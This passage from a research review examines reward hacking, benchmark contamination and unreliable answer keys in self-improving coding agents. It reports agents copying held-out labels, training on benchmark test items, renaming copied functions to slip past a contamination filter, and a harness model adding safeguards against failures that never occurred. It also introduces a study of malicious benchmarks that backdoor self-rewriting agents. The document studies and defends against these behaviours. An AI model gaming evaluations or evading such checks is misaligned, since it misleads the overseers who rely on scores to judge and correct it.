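Changing the instructions had a larger effect. All 12 runs exploited the labels under the default prompt. When the prompt asked the agent to treat the labels as a held-out test set and not as training or tuning data, nine still did. Claude Opus 4.6 reread that reminder and decided against training on the labels, but copied them into its predictions. When the prompt explicitly banned using the labels for training, tuning, calibration or direct prediction, one of 12 runs exploited them.

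### Shortcuts in the training data

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, found a much weaker effect of instructions. They built three artificial prediction tasks, each with a shortcut that raises the public score and fails on hidden data. In one task, each row of data belongs to an entity, such as a customer, and the value to predict is

$$y = \beta^{\top} x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

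Here $x$ contains the row's features, $\beta$ is a fixed set of weights, and $b_e$ is a random amount specific to entity $e$. The features account for 40% of the variance in $y$, the entity for another 40%, and noise for the remaining 20%. A model that uses only the features can learn $\beta$ but leaves 60% of the variance unexplained, so its typical error is about 0.77 standard deviations. The shortcut of averaging the four training values for the same entity also captures $b_e$ and reduces the error to about 0.5. The hidden data contains only new entities, so there are no training values to average, and a program that falls back on the overall mean has an error of 1.0.

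In the second task, the training data contains planted near-copies of the public test rows, and an agent can copy their values. In the third, the labels are random and binary, so any accuracy reliably above 50% on the public set comes from fitting those particular labels.

Seven agents completed 1,258 runs that two language models could judge. On average, the judges classified 57.1% of them as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the entity task, 72.5% on the near-copies and 16.3% on the coin flips. The shortcuts showed up clearly in the hidden data. In runs on the first two tasks where a judge reported reward hacking, the median error was 1.005 higher on the hidden data than on the public data, compared with 0.012 in other runs. But the judges saw the hidden scores before deciding, which partly explains why their verdicts matched those scores.

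The judges were told to count a submission as reward hacking even if ordinary optimisation led the agent to the shortcut, so the 57.1% figure should not be read as a rate of cheating. Averaging a customer's past values is a sensible way to predict that customer's future ones, and in the basic version of the entity task, the agent had no reason to expect only new customers. The public test set contained the same customers as the training data, which suggested that the agent would see them again.

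In half of the runs, the prompt warned that an improvement did not count as a success if it depended on leakage, duplicated data or overlapping entities. With this warning, the average rate of reward hacking fell from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the change, with a fall of 24 points. Four of the seven models showed no significant reduction, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8 points, which was also not significant. In a follow-up, requiring agents to label each experiment as valid, invalid or unsure did not help.

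| Instruction | Rate without it | Rate with it | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the labels as a held-out test set (Chen and colleagues) | 100% | 75% | 12 |
| Explicit ban on using the labels (Chen and colleagues) | 100% | 8.3% | 12 |
| Reject gains that depend on leakage or overlap (Prasad and colleagues) | 60.2% | 54.0% | about 630 |
| Judge the validity of each experiment, added to the rule above (Prasad and colleagues) | 55.6% | 56.3% | 63 and 71 |

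The kind of instruction probably explains part of the difference. The successful ban named a specific act, copying a column of labels, which an agent can easily recognise. The BaitBench rule required agents to work out whether a gain depended on overlap in the data, and then to give up that gain. In 17% of the runs that both judges classified as reward hacking, the agent questioned the method's validity in its notes but submitted it anyway. When the same agent took the shortcut both with and without the rule, it was more likely to call the shortcut invalid in its notes when the rule was present.

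Asking an agent to review its own work for gaming gave equally erratic results in the earlier version of SpecBench. On KernelBench, two of the four review schedules cut the rate from 78.5% to about 60%, and the other two had no benefit. On ALE-Bench, one of the schedules that had worked on KernelBench raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%. Such instructions are easy to add, but a team would still need the hidden data to find out whether they had worked.

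### Hidden tests that reject correct code

All of these measurements depend on hidden tests failing only incorrect programs. EvilGenie set aside nine problems whose tests accepted only one of several valid answers or contradicted the problem. These faulty tests often left agents no legitimate way to pass, and agents gamed them in nine of 27 submissions, compared with five of 435 on the sound problems.

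Similar defects affect the main benchmarks for coding agents. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

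- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details that the problem did not mention. One problem asks a tool called Pylint to use Python's type hints in its diagrams. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so a working solution that gives the function another name fails before any test runs.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for extra features. One problem describes a single bug in a root-finding function from the SymPy mathematics library. The tests come from a code change that fixed three bugs, so an agent that fixes only the one described will fail.
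- The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

The audit concentrated on problems that a strong model found difficult, so the 59.4% fault rate applies only to the problems it covered. It corresponds to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, not counting any faults in the rest.

An agent that remembers the original project can pass a narrow test that an equally good programmer without that memory would fail. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the description didn't state and that the model associated with a later release of the software. When a problem is this hard to solve from its description, passing its hidden test is evidence of leakage.

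OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. A day later, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of the full set that classed 15% to 24% of its problems as unsolvable. OpenAI's own later review, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, put the share of broken tasks at about 30%. In one example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description specified one space and the hidden test required two.

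If every broken task rejected correct work, an agent that simply followed the instructions could score no more than about 70%. According to The Decoder, the best models had reached 80.3%. Some of the broken tasks instead accept incomplete fixes, which may explain part of the excess. Lucky guesses and memorised solutions could explain more of it.

*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) measures how often coding agents fail tests that rely on details missing from the task description. Ding built a program that compares each test with its task description and looks for names, file paths and exact messages that an agent could not have inferred. On SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded stages of software projects, 25 stages had tests that relied on such a name or path. The affected units of code failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable units. In a more direct test,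 Ding withheld one hidden name from the reference solution, and the unit's tests then failed to compile in 126 of 128 cases.

Removing the affected tests barely changed the ranking of agents on SWE-Milestone, so a benchmark with narrow tests may still put agents in roughly the right order, even though their scores are too low. A rough ranking is less useful in a self-improving loop, which often chooses between versions of one agent that differ by a few points. Ding found that the affected tests favoured agents that reproduced the original project's names, so a loop that used those tests for selection could keep changes that made an agent better at guessing names.

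How often this fault occurs depends heavily on how the benchmark was built. Across four more benchmarks, Ding found unstated requirements in a third or more of the tasks where the descriptions came from release notes or model-written summaries, but almost none where the developers had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, the hidden requirements that its tests assume, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

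### Hidden tests that accept wrong code

Hidden tests can also be too weak. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a language model to write incorrect patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified problems and ran them against the official tests. For 14 of the problems, at least one wrong patch passed. All 14 came from two of the benchmark's 12 software projects, so the rate may not hold for the others.

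Rajan then looked at 134 published sets of results. Among problems that people had rated as equally difficult, success rates were 14 percentage points higher on the 14 problems with weak tests than on the other 35. We would expect this if agents often submit incorrect patches that weak tests accept. However, the published margin of error, about 2 points either way, is too narrow because it was calculated as if the 134 results were independent, when they all concern the same 49 problems. If the 14 problems with weak tests happened to be slightly easier than their ratings suggest, nearly every model would show the same advantage.

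Tests added to block wrong patches can themselves be wrong. When Rajan had a language model write such tests, 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result failed on the official, correct solution. Some imported code incorrectly, and one expected a function to do the opposite of what its documentation described. A second language model had reviewed the tests and approved many of the ones that failed. Rajan also tried running each new test on the official solution first and asking for another if it failed. The reviewing model approved the resulting repairs for nine of the 11 problems selected for repair.

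That check cannot find a test that is too narrow. The official Pylint fix contains a function called `get_annotation`, so it passes the test that rejects everyone else's fixes. To find such a test, a team needs correct solutions written by people or agents who have not seen the official one. A correct kernel exposed the overly strict KernelBench grader in this way.

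## Training experiments that vary where the answer key comes from

A team that distrusts a benchmark's tests can ask outsiders for more solutions and see which ones fail. This is rarely practical in self-play, because the model may write thousands of new tasks in every round that all need answers immediately. The usual shortcut is to run the model's own program and use its output as the answer key. As in the earlier sorting example, any error in the program then carries over into the key, and the loop trains the model on it.

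### One task, two answer keys

Chauhan and colleagues compared answer keys from different sources in a loop where one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, writes the tasks, solves them and trains on the results. They first fine-tuned the model to misread "at most n" as "below n", and to count from zero when asked for "the k-th smallest" item. With invented numbers, one task passes through the loop like this:

1. **Generate.** The model writes a specification, "return how many prices are at most the limit". It also writes a program and a call, with the prices 3, 7, 5, 7, 9 and the limit 7. The correct answer is 4, but the program counts only prices below 7.
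2. **Build the key.** In one version of the experiment, the loop runs the model's own program and gets 2. In another, a copy of the model from before the planting reads the specification and writes its own program, which gives 4 on the same call.
3. **Solve.** The model answers eight times. It sees the specification and the call, but neither program. Suppose that six answers are 2, one is 3 and one is 4.
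4. **Filter.** The loop keeps a task if between one and seven of the eight answers match the key. This task passes with either key.
5. **Train.** The loop fine-tunes the model on up to two of the matching solutions. With the key from its own code, the model learns to answer 2. With the independent key, it learns to answer 4.

In the first round of one run, the key from the model's own code matched the misreading on all 431 checkable "at most" tasks.

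The table shows how often the model gave the correct answer on 100 separate test items after three rounds. The control runs had no tasks on the planted misreadings.

| Run | Before the loop | Key from own code | Control | Independent key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong planting, run 1 | 3% | 0% | 2% | 58% |
| Strong planting, run 2 | 3% | 1% | 2% | 28% |
| Weak planting, run 1 | 5% | 2% | 4% | 23% |
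| Weak planting, run 2 | 5% | 3% | 4% | 29% |

Training the model on its own answer keys sometimes made it more consistently wrong. In the weakly planted runs, the share of answers that followed the misreading rose from 75% to 83% and 88%, mainly because the model made fewer ordinary counting mistakes.

Random errors in a key do much less harm. Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that a wrong answer earns the reward and $\rho^-$ the chance that a correct answer does not. If these chances are the same for every task and answer, a correct answer earns on average

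$$(1-\rho^-) - \rho^+$$

more than a wrong one. With both error rates at 10%, the advantage is still 0.8, so training favours correct answers. But in the example above, the key from the model's own code always accepts 2 and always rejects 4. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with imperfect graders, calls such errors systematic and notes that a model can learn to exploit them, which it cannot do with random ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that systematic errors can stop a model's progress or make it worse.

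### Three conditions for a correction

For a training task to correct a false belief directly, it has to meet three conditions. Write $y^*$ for the true answer, $b$ for the answer that the belief gives, $\kappa$ for the key, and $h$ for the number of the eight answers that match the key:

- **The generator writes a relevant task**, one where $b \ne y^*$. A limit of 100 in the example would teach nothing, since both readings count all five prices.
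- **The key is right**, so $\kappa = y^*$.
- **The solver sometimes succeeds**, so $1 \le h \le 7$. If no answer matches the key, the loop has no correct solution to train on.

The last condition is hard to meet when a belief is strong. A solver that is right once in ten attempts has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight, but one that is right once in a thousand has only a 0.8% chance. The model counted from zero in nearly every answer about "the k-th smallest". In one run, the independent key was correct on 395 of 428 such tasks in the first round, yet only one task passed the filter. After six rounds, the error rate had fallen only from 100% to 96%. Some reinforcement learning methods have the same limitation, because they learn by comparing several answers to one task and get no signal when all of them fail.

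The number of tasks that meet each condition helps to explain why a correction failed, but it did not predict how quickly a successful one happened. The run with the fewest "at most" tasks in its first training set (nine) corrected that misreading fastest. In another run, for unknown reasons, the counting error began to decline after the model had trained on only eight relevant tasks.

### New errors after a correction

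The model that learned to read "at most" correctly also came to count too many prices when the limit was not in the list. With the same five prices and a limit of 8, the correct answer is 4, and the old misreading also gives 4 because no price equals 8. After training with the independent key, the model increasingly counted the 9 as well and answered 5. In the run with the fastest correction, the share of answers that were too high on items of this kind rose from 7% to 38% after three rounds and to 46% after six. Accuracy on items with the limit in the list reached 88% over the same six rounds, so a test made only of those items would have shown an almost complete fix.

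Nearly all the training tasks fitted both the correct rule and the false one. When the limit is itself a price in the list, counting every price up to and including the limit gives the same total as counting up to the nearest price at or above it. The generator left the limit out of the list in only 4 of 10,924 tasks. The filter also checked only final answers. Of the 840 training solutions that the researchers could parse, 11% listed a price above the limit and still reached the right total. The examples used to plant the false rule always had the limit in the list, which may also have contributed.

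Chauhan and colleagues tried to fill the gap by asking the generator for tasks without the limit in the list. It wrote none in 2,061 checkable attempts. Often it changed the specification instead, for example by adding that "the cap value itself does not count". The independent program followed the new wording, so its key was correct for the task as written but agreed with the old misreading. Given the same request, the original model left the limit out in 27% of its tasks, though it also often rewrote the specification.

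The size of the correction is also uncertain. The runs were short, each round used at most 466 training examples, and the errors came from templates. The independent key had an unusual advantage, because the researchers knew its author did not share the planted error. A team that doesn't know which false beliefs its model holds can't choose the key's author that way, so Chauhan and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound. They did not test a key from another family of models.

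### When the interpreter's output is the right answer

Running the generator's program gives a sound key if the task is to predict what that program prints. Chauhan and colleagues used such tasks to study errors that Qwen3-4B-Base already made. Python rounds ties to the nearest even number, so 54.5 becomes 54, but the model usually answered 55. It made this kind of error in about 61% of its answers. After three rounds of training with keys from execution, the rate was 4% in both runs, compared with 37% and 56% in runs without relevant tasks. Keys from execution had preserved the "at most" error, but they mostly removed this one because the question was about Python's behaviour.

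In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) trained a related model, Qwen3-4B, on the same kind of task in Lua. The model writes programs and predicts each one's output four times. If any prediction is wrong, the program and the interpreter's output go into a pool. Each round trains the original model afresh on the whole pool, which grew from 300 programs to 900 and then 2,100. Because the model learns from the interpreter's answer instead of its own successful attempts, it can also learn from tasks it failed every time, which avoids the third condition above.

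The interpreter and the final exam were both independent of the model. A separate program held the exam and released only total scores. On 2,340 test programs drawn after training ended, average accuracy across four runs rose from 8.3% to 8.7%, 13.8% and then 16.7% over three rounds. An earlier exam had shown a large gain in the first round, but it contained only items the original model had failed, so some improvement was likely by chance. On the final exam, the first round made no clear difference, and the result missed the success criteria that Schröder had registered in advance.

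Much of the improvement did not require a loop. When Schröder trained the model once, on 2,100 programs proposed by the original model, it scored 14.6%. The loop scored 2.1 points higher (95% interval −0.2 to 4.6). The original model scored at least 47.3% on the exam when it could reason before answering, so the training improved its immediate predictions without taking it beyond what it could already work out. Three earlier versions of the procedure failed to meet their criteria for individual runs.

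### Admitting tasks and rewarding answers

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separately varied which tasks enter a self-play loop's training pool and how the solver earns its reward. They also used Qwen3-4B-Base and output prediction. A strict gate admits a program only if it runs successfully and gives the same output twice. Without the gate, the loop accepts anything it can parse as a task.

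The solver earned its reward either by matching the program's real output or by agreeing with its own other answers. In the second case, an answer shared by 12 of 16 attempts earns 12/16, even if it is wrong. The researchers ran the experiment in Python and in a small artificial language whose programs always return a single integer. Where a cell has two figures, the first comes from a run in which the task writer's reward used the program's real output, and the second from a run in which it used the output the task writer had stated.

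| Gate | Solver's reward | Python accuracy (14% at start) | Artificial language (53% at start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Match the real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agree with its other answers | 67%, 67% | 63%, 60% |
| Off | Match the real output | 0.2%, 0.6% | 50%, 58% |
| Off | Agree with its other answers | 0.2%, 0.7% | 38%, 18% |

Without the gate, the Python runs failed in two ways. A solver rewarded for agreement soon gave the same wrong answer every time. When the reward depended on real output, the pool filled with programs whose output changed between runs, such as one that prints a set of words in varying order. Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more than the reward. The Python results support this, but the results for the artificial language are more mixed. Its outputs are always stable, and without the gate, accuracy held steady or fell depending on the reward.

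The team also let some invalid tasks through while using agreement as the reward. Accuracy was 67% with a strict gate and 65% when the gate admitted 20% of invalid tasks, but it fell to 0.4% when the gate admitted 40%. Even then, an average over several kinds of test looked normal. Comparing the solver's agreement with its accuracy on the training tasks could have given an earlier warning, because the two had begun to diverge when the gate admitted only 5%. The precise threshold is uncertain. A 5% leak from the start hardly affected final accuracy, but the same leak introduced after 150 steps left it at 48%, compared with 69% under a strict gate.

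This gate would not have stopped the "at most" error, because the program that counts prices below 7 runs without errors and returns 2 every time. Agreement would not help either, since a solver that gives 2 in seven of eight answers would earn 7/8 for each of those seven answers.

### An independent program on invalid inputs

An answer key can also fail when a different author wrote the reference program. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had two Qwen models write tests for programming-contest problems. The expected outputs came from one program that the contest had accepted. A search procedure altered the model's test inputs and kept the tests that exposed the most faulty submissions. The study then measured the final tests on other faulty submissions. No model's weights changed, but a self-improving loop could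 use such tests as its oracle.

The accepted program was independent of the model, but nobody had checked that the new inputs were valid. Suppose a problem specifies a list with at least one number, and an altered test supplies an empty list. The accepted program prints 0 and other programs crash, so the other programs all look faulty. To detect such cases, Liang and colleagues ran the selected tests on further accepted programs and discarded any test on which the programs disagreed.

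The table gives the increase in the share of faulty submissions caught, in percentage points, compared with the model's unaltered tests.

| Problems and model | Gain with one reference | Gain after the audit | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development set, Qwen2.5 | 10.58 | −0.02 | 10.60 |
| Development set, Qwen3.5 | 13.38 | −1.47 | 14.85 |
| External set, Qwen2.5 | 11.58 | 2.12 | 9.46 |
| External set, Qwen3.5 | 12.57 | 2.18 | 10.39 |

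Most of the apparent progress came from tests that the other accepted programs did not support. A single extra program cut the apparent gains to about 4 points. After the audit, asking the model for more tests from scratch worked 6 to 19 points better than altering its existing ones, with the same number of candidates.

When accepted programs disagree on an input, the input is usually invalid. Two software engineering students reviewed 300 of the disputed inputs without seeing how any program had behaved. Weighting their joint verdicts to represent all the disputed inputs gives 94.4% invalid and 3.6% valid. Discarding every disputed test would therefore lose a few good ones, possibly including tests of rare cases that some accepted programs get wrong.

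The team also tested whether the models learned from feedback about which faults each test had exposed. In a separate three-round loop, some runs received the real results and others shuffled ones. On the external problems, real feedback changed the detection rate by +0.13 points for one model and −0.50 for the other. A follow-up on new problems gave +1.99 and +0.28. The larger gain disappeared when the researchers equalised the number of usable tests, so the value of detailed feedback remains unclear.

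### Correct tests and unrealistic tasks

*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) used an oracle that the generator did not write. Its tasks came from BigCodeBench, a public collection of Python problems with tests and correct solutions. One model inserted a bug into a correct solution and then tried to repair it, and the existing tests checked the repair. The model earned a reward for inserting bugs that it fixed in some but not all of its four attempts.

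These tests can show that a program is broken, but not that the bug resembles a real one. As training went on, the model invented harder bugs, and its ability to repair human-made ones improved at first and then declined. The remedy, called anchoring, mixes a reference set of 900 bugs from people and language models into the repair training and gives the generator a bonus for writing similar bugs.

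| Origin of the bug | Ordinary self-play | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| Language-model error, edited by people | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.6% | 21.3% |
| Average | 29.1% | 36.1% |

The untrained model averaged 25.8%. Self-play averaged 29.5% with only reference bugs mixed in and 30.9% with only the similarity bonus, so most of the benefit came from using both. Each result covers the same 127 problems, so the improvement on bugs written by people amounts to about two more repairs. The largest gains were on errors from two language models that had also supplied reference bugs. Anchoring therefore helps most clearly when a team already has examples of the bugs it expects to meet. Choi and colleagues tested only single Python functions, not whole projects.

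### Which kinds of independence matter

Hiding the key did not help in the "at most" experiment, because the solver had the same weights as the program's author and made the same mistake. Hiding the code from whoever writes the tests is more useful. As noted earlier, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that tests written after the faulty code detected 14% of faults, while independent tests detected 25%. The same five language models wrote both kinds, and the independent tests came from a new conversation that contained only the task description. Asking the models to reason step by step or check their own tests did not remove the disadvantage of seeing the code. Even the independent tests missed three-quarters of the faults, so hiding the code is only a partial substitute for having a different author write the tests.

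Having a second author write the answer key helps only where that author doesn't make the same error as the first. The original Qwen model didn't misread "at most", but it sometimes counted from zero when asked for "the k-th smallest" item, and produced the wrong key on up to 34% of those tasks. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a similar problem with language models that judge answers without a key. Self-play raised the judge's approval to about 90% while accuracy stayed flat, and judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers. *Code-A1* (2026) trains separate models to write code and tests, and rewards the test writer for exposing faults. This removes a model's incentive to write easy tests for its own code, but two models can still misread a sentence in the same way, so a record showing that different models wrote the code and the tests does not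 rule out shared errors.

The most direct protection is to check the work against the specification. In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) did this with formal verification, in which a computer proves that a program meets a mathematical specification for every permitted input. When they removed the check and trained on every solution, the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell by about half on all three benchmarks, from 65.6% to 31.8% on one of them. But the model still wrote the new specifications, and the loop checked only that they were well formed. A specification that requires a sorted list, but doesn't require it to contain the original items, would accept a program that always returns an empty list.

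When the model might misunderstand a task, the specification has to come from outside the loop, and the answer key has to come from an author who does not share the misunderstanding. Tasks such as predicting what a program prints need neither, because an interpreter and a check that the output is stable are enough. Anchored Self-Play shows that a loop with sound tests can still train on the wrong problems, so a team also needs outside examples of the work it wants the model to do.

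## Recording where training and test material came from

An answer key protects a team only if the team can check that it came from outside the loop. The team also needs to be able to check that training examples are unrelated to the final test. After dozens of rounds of generated tasks, rewritten prompts and retrained models, nobody can do either from memory, so the loop has to keep records as it runs.

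### A graph of inputs

A working design gives every task, test, training example, agent version and grader version a record with a content hash, an author (a person, model or program), a date and links to its inputs. A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, so the hash identifies an exact version, which a name like `tests_final.py` does not.

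Suppose the team with the sorting library kept these records, with short labels in place of hashes:

| Record | What it is | Author | Date | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T7 | Hidden test: sort 2, 2, 1 | Team member | 3 March | None |
| R12 | Report on the tests that agent A8 failed | Grader G2 | 9 March | T7, A8, G2 |
| N4 | Note: "mishandles repeated values" | Diagnosing model | 9 March | R12 |
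| P31 | Practice task: list the prices 5, 5, 3 from cheapest to dearest | Task-writing model | 10 March | N4 |
| E88 | Training example: P31 with a solution | A8 | 10 March | P31, A8 |
| A9 | Retrained agent | Training program | 11 March | A8, E88 |

To check E88, a query follows the input links backwards until they run out. If $I(x)$ is the set of direct inputs of $x$, its full ancestry is

$$\mathrm{Anc}(x) = I(x)\,\cup \bigcup_{y\in I(x)} \mathrm{Anc}(y)$$

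For E88 the query returns P31, A8, N4, R12, G2 and T7, plus everything A8 and G2 were derived from. T7 is a hidden test, so E88 derives from test material, even though the two share no wording. A forward query from T7 finds A9. The team can then drop E88 and retrain from A8, or move T7 to the visible tests and write a new hidden one.

An item can descend from a test without copying it. The only information that passed from T7 to E88 was the hint that repeated values cause trouble. If the graph also linked each agent to the tests that selected it, nearly everything in a long run would descend from nearly every test, and the query would no longer be informative. Each link therefore needs a type, so that a team can treat "copied from" differently from "written after reading" or "selected by".

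### A shared vocabulary and a signature

*PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) recommendation, provides a standard vocabulary for such graphs. It builds them from three kinds of thing, which the documentation for the software library prov describes. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a dataset. An *activity* happens over a period of time and acts on entities, as a training run does. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. A coding agent can therefore be a PROV agent when it writes E88 and an entity when a training run produces its next version. Relations such as `used`, `wasGeneratedBy`, `wasDerivedFrom` and `wasAssociatedWith` connect entities, activities and agents.

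PROV describes a graph, but anyone can write down a false one. Software suppliers have worked on this problem for years, because an attacker who replaces a program after its authors have tested it can reach every customer. One result is in-toto, a format for signed statements about how software came into being. According to Xygeni's *attestation format*, an in-toto link records one step, with its inputs and its products. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that uses such statements. Its record of a build has three main parts, as VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* describes:

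- the *subject*, which lists the hashes of the outputs;
- the *build definition*, which gives the type of build, its settings and the inputs it depended on;
- the *run details*, which identify the builder and the particular run.

In a self-improving loop, the "build" could be a grading run, with the score file as the subject and the hashes of the agent, the tests and the grader as the inputs. A reader would check the signature and recompute the hashes to confirm that the score belongs to this agent and came from this version of the grader.

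The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but whether the statement was true depends on the builder. *SLSA* acknowledges this and recommends hardening a small number of platforms, then checking their many products automatically. *package v1*, the documentation of a code library for in-toto, likewise describes the builder as trusted to have done the work correctly and filled in the record. The grading service must therefore keep the signing key out of the coding agent's reach, since an agent with the key could sign any score.

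Some inputs can go unrecorded. SLSA does not directly log a build's communication with the platform's caches, though anything from them that changes the build's definition should appear among the inputs. In the contract-analysis loop described earlier, the agent found the answers in cached result files. A loop should record every cache read as an input. SLSA also does not cover code quality or malicious producers, and an artifact's security level does not reflect the level of its dependencies. A training set with a flawless signed record can therefore still contain a downloaded file of unknown origin.

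### Keeping the candidates that lost

Zhou and colleagues recommend preserving the initial agent, the task order, the update history, the evaluator version, and both adopted and rejected candidates. They also recommend recording, with each retained update, the conditions under which it worked, including the software environment and what the tests covered.

Rejected candidates are the easiest records to discard, but without them nobody can tell how many candidates the loop tried. A log of only the seven rewrites that AIDE² accepted would omit the other 92. That number matters because, even with candidates fixed in advance, the simple bound on 500 tests allows an error of 7.5 percentage points for seven candidates and 9.1 for 99.

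*SCOPE* (2026), a system in which an agent tunes video world models, writes a compact record of every attempted update. The record contains hashes of the system's state before the attempt, the proposed change, the development evidence behind it, and the state afterwards. It also lists the decision to accept or reject, and the outcome of each check with its reasons. A proposal is admissible only if the parent it names has the same hash as the current state. After a rejection, the system restores that state exactly, so anyone can verify that the failed proposal left no changes by checking that the hashes from before and after match. The update process has no access to held-out scores.

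A correct file hash does not prove that the running agent used the file. *AgentEvolver* (2026) describes rolling back one version because the system had not correctly applied the intended prompt change. Testing the text of the new prompt would have missed this. The failed version remained in the history, and the paper concludes that the stored file, the loaded behaviour and the version number must all agree.

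Linking rules to evidence can also expose rules that have none. In 15 of 60 runs of an experiment described by Zhou and colleagues, a model maintaining a harness added a safeguard against a violation that had never happened. It did so when harmless input resembled a familiar rule, and never on featureless input. If every rule had to link to the failure that prompted it, a query could list the rules whose links pointed to no recorded failure. GitHub Copilot already does something similar by storing a source with each fact about a code repository and rechecking the fact against the current code before using it.

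Most systems are not built for such queries. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, counts 153 of 435 works as covering provenance, but finds that most of these keep static logs and few maintain a lineage that a program can search and prune. Coverage is thinnest for the step where an agent condenses many memories into one, which is when provenance links are easiest to lose.

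### Separating tasks by date

A provenance query usually can't trace material back past the base model, because few teams have a list of what that model was trained on. Teams can partly work around this by using dates. If a task and its solution first appeared after the model's training data ended, the model cannot have learned the solution from that data. LiveCodeBench orders its programming problems by date for this reason, and SWE-rebench keeps collecting new tasks from software projects. According to Zhou and colleagues, the SWE-rebench results suggest that contamination has inflated some scores on SWE-bench Verified.

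In a self-improving loop the cut-off moves. Let $c(y)$ be the date of the newest outside material in record $y$. A test $x$ that first appeared on date $d(x)$ is safe for agent $A$ only if

$$d(x) > \max_{y\,\in\,\mathrm{Anc}(A)} c(y)$$

Suppose the base model's data ends in January, a downloaded training set runs to March, and the agent saved notes from a web search in June. The cut-off is June, because the notes could contain the solution to a task from May, even though that task is newer than the base model's data.

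A recent task may still contain old material. A contest problem may restate an old one, and a project may fix a bug by copying a repair that another project made years before. Zhou and colleagues therefore favour separating tasks by repository and type of defect as well as by date, since tasks from one project often share files, interfaces and tests. A lower score on recent tasks is weak evidence of contamination by itself, because those tasks may be harder, as the rebuilt ImageNet test was.

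### Agents that trained on the benchmark

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) told coding agents to train a small language model to do well on a chosen benchmark. Each agent had ten hours on one graphics processor, internet access and a free choice of data and methods, but the rules banned training on the benchmark's test data. There were four base models and seven benchmarks, and the leading agents attempted each of the 28 combinations three times.

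An audit of newly added agents raised 23 contamination flags across five of them. Claude Opus 4.6, which also had the highest average score, received 12 flags in 84 runs, about one for every seven. Gemini 3.1 Pro received none. Eight of the 12 flags for Opus 4.6 involved HumanEval, a set of Python exercises used in only 12 of its 84 runs. If no run received two flags, the audit flagged two-thirds of its HumanEval runs.

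To find these cases, Rank and colleagues had a language model read each run's code, training scripts and data pipeline. Some agents left comments that made this easy, such as "EXACT BFCL sample 69 and 70" in a script by Opus 4.6 (BFCL is a test of calling software functions correctly). An agent that left no such comments would have been harder to catch. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the model can both miss real cases and flag false ones.

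The more common check searches the training data for strings that also occur in the test. This catches direct copies but misses paraphrases. The hidden test T7 and the practice task P31, for example, share no phrase that a search could find. The table lists the four routes that Rank and colleagues observed. Its last column is inferred from how text matching works, not measured.

| Route | Example | Would text matching find it? |
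|---|---|---|
| Loading the benchmark as training data | MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA science questions and repeated them ten times | Yes |
| Pasting test questions into a script as "synthetic" data | Opus 4.6 copied problems and added `_custom` to the function names | Yes, if it compares the full text |
| Writing new examples aimed at known failures | Opus 4.6 studied the BFCL items its model had failed | Often not |
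| Using a dataset that contains derived problems | CodeFeedback-Filtered-Instruction includes problems derived from HumanEval | Only where the wording survived |

The second route shows that a small change can defeat a narrow filter. In another run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to follow the rules by discarding any training example that defined one of more than 70 HumanEval functions. The filter searched for the exact function name followed by a bracket, so a function with `_custom` added to the end of its name would have passed.

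A lineage graph could catch the last two routes even without shared wording, provided that it logged the agent's reading of the evaluation results and the dataset's own sources. It would also have helped when GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on BFCL's evaluation questions, which may have been an honest mistake. The public copy of the benchmark stores those questions in a subset named "train", and the agent often failed to notice what the subset contained.

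### Benchmarks from untrusted sources

In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler, the program that turns source code into runnable software, with a hidden flaw that it reinserted whenever it compiled a clean copy of its own source code. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested whether a malicious benchmark could have a similar effect on coding agents that rewrite themselves. They used the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA).

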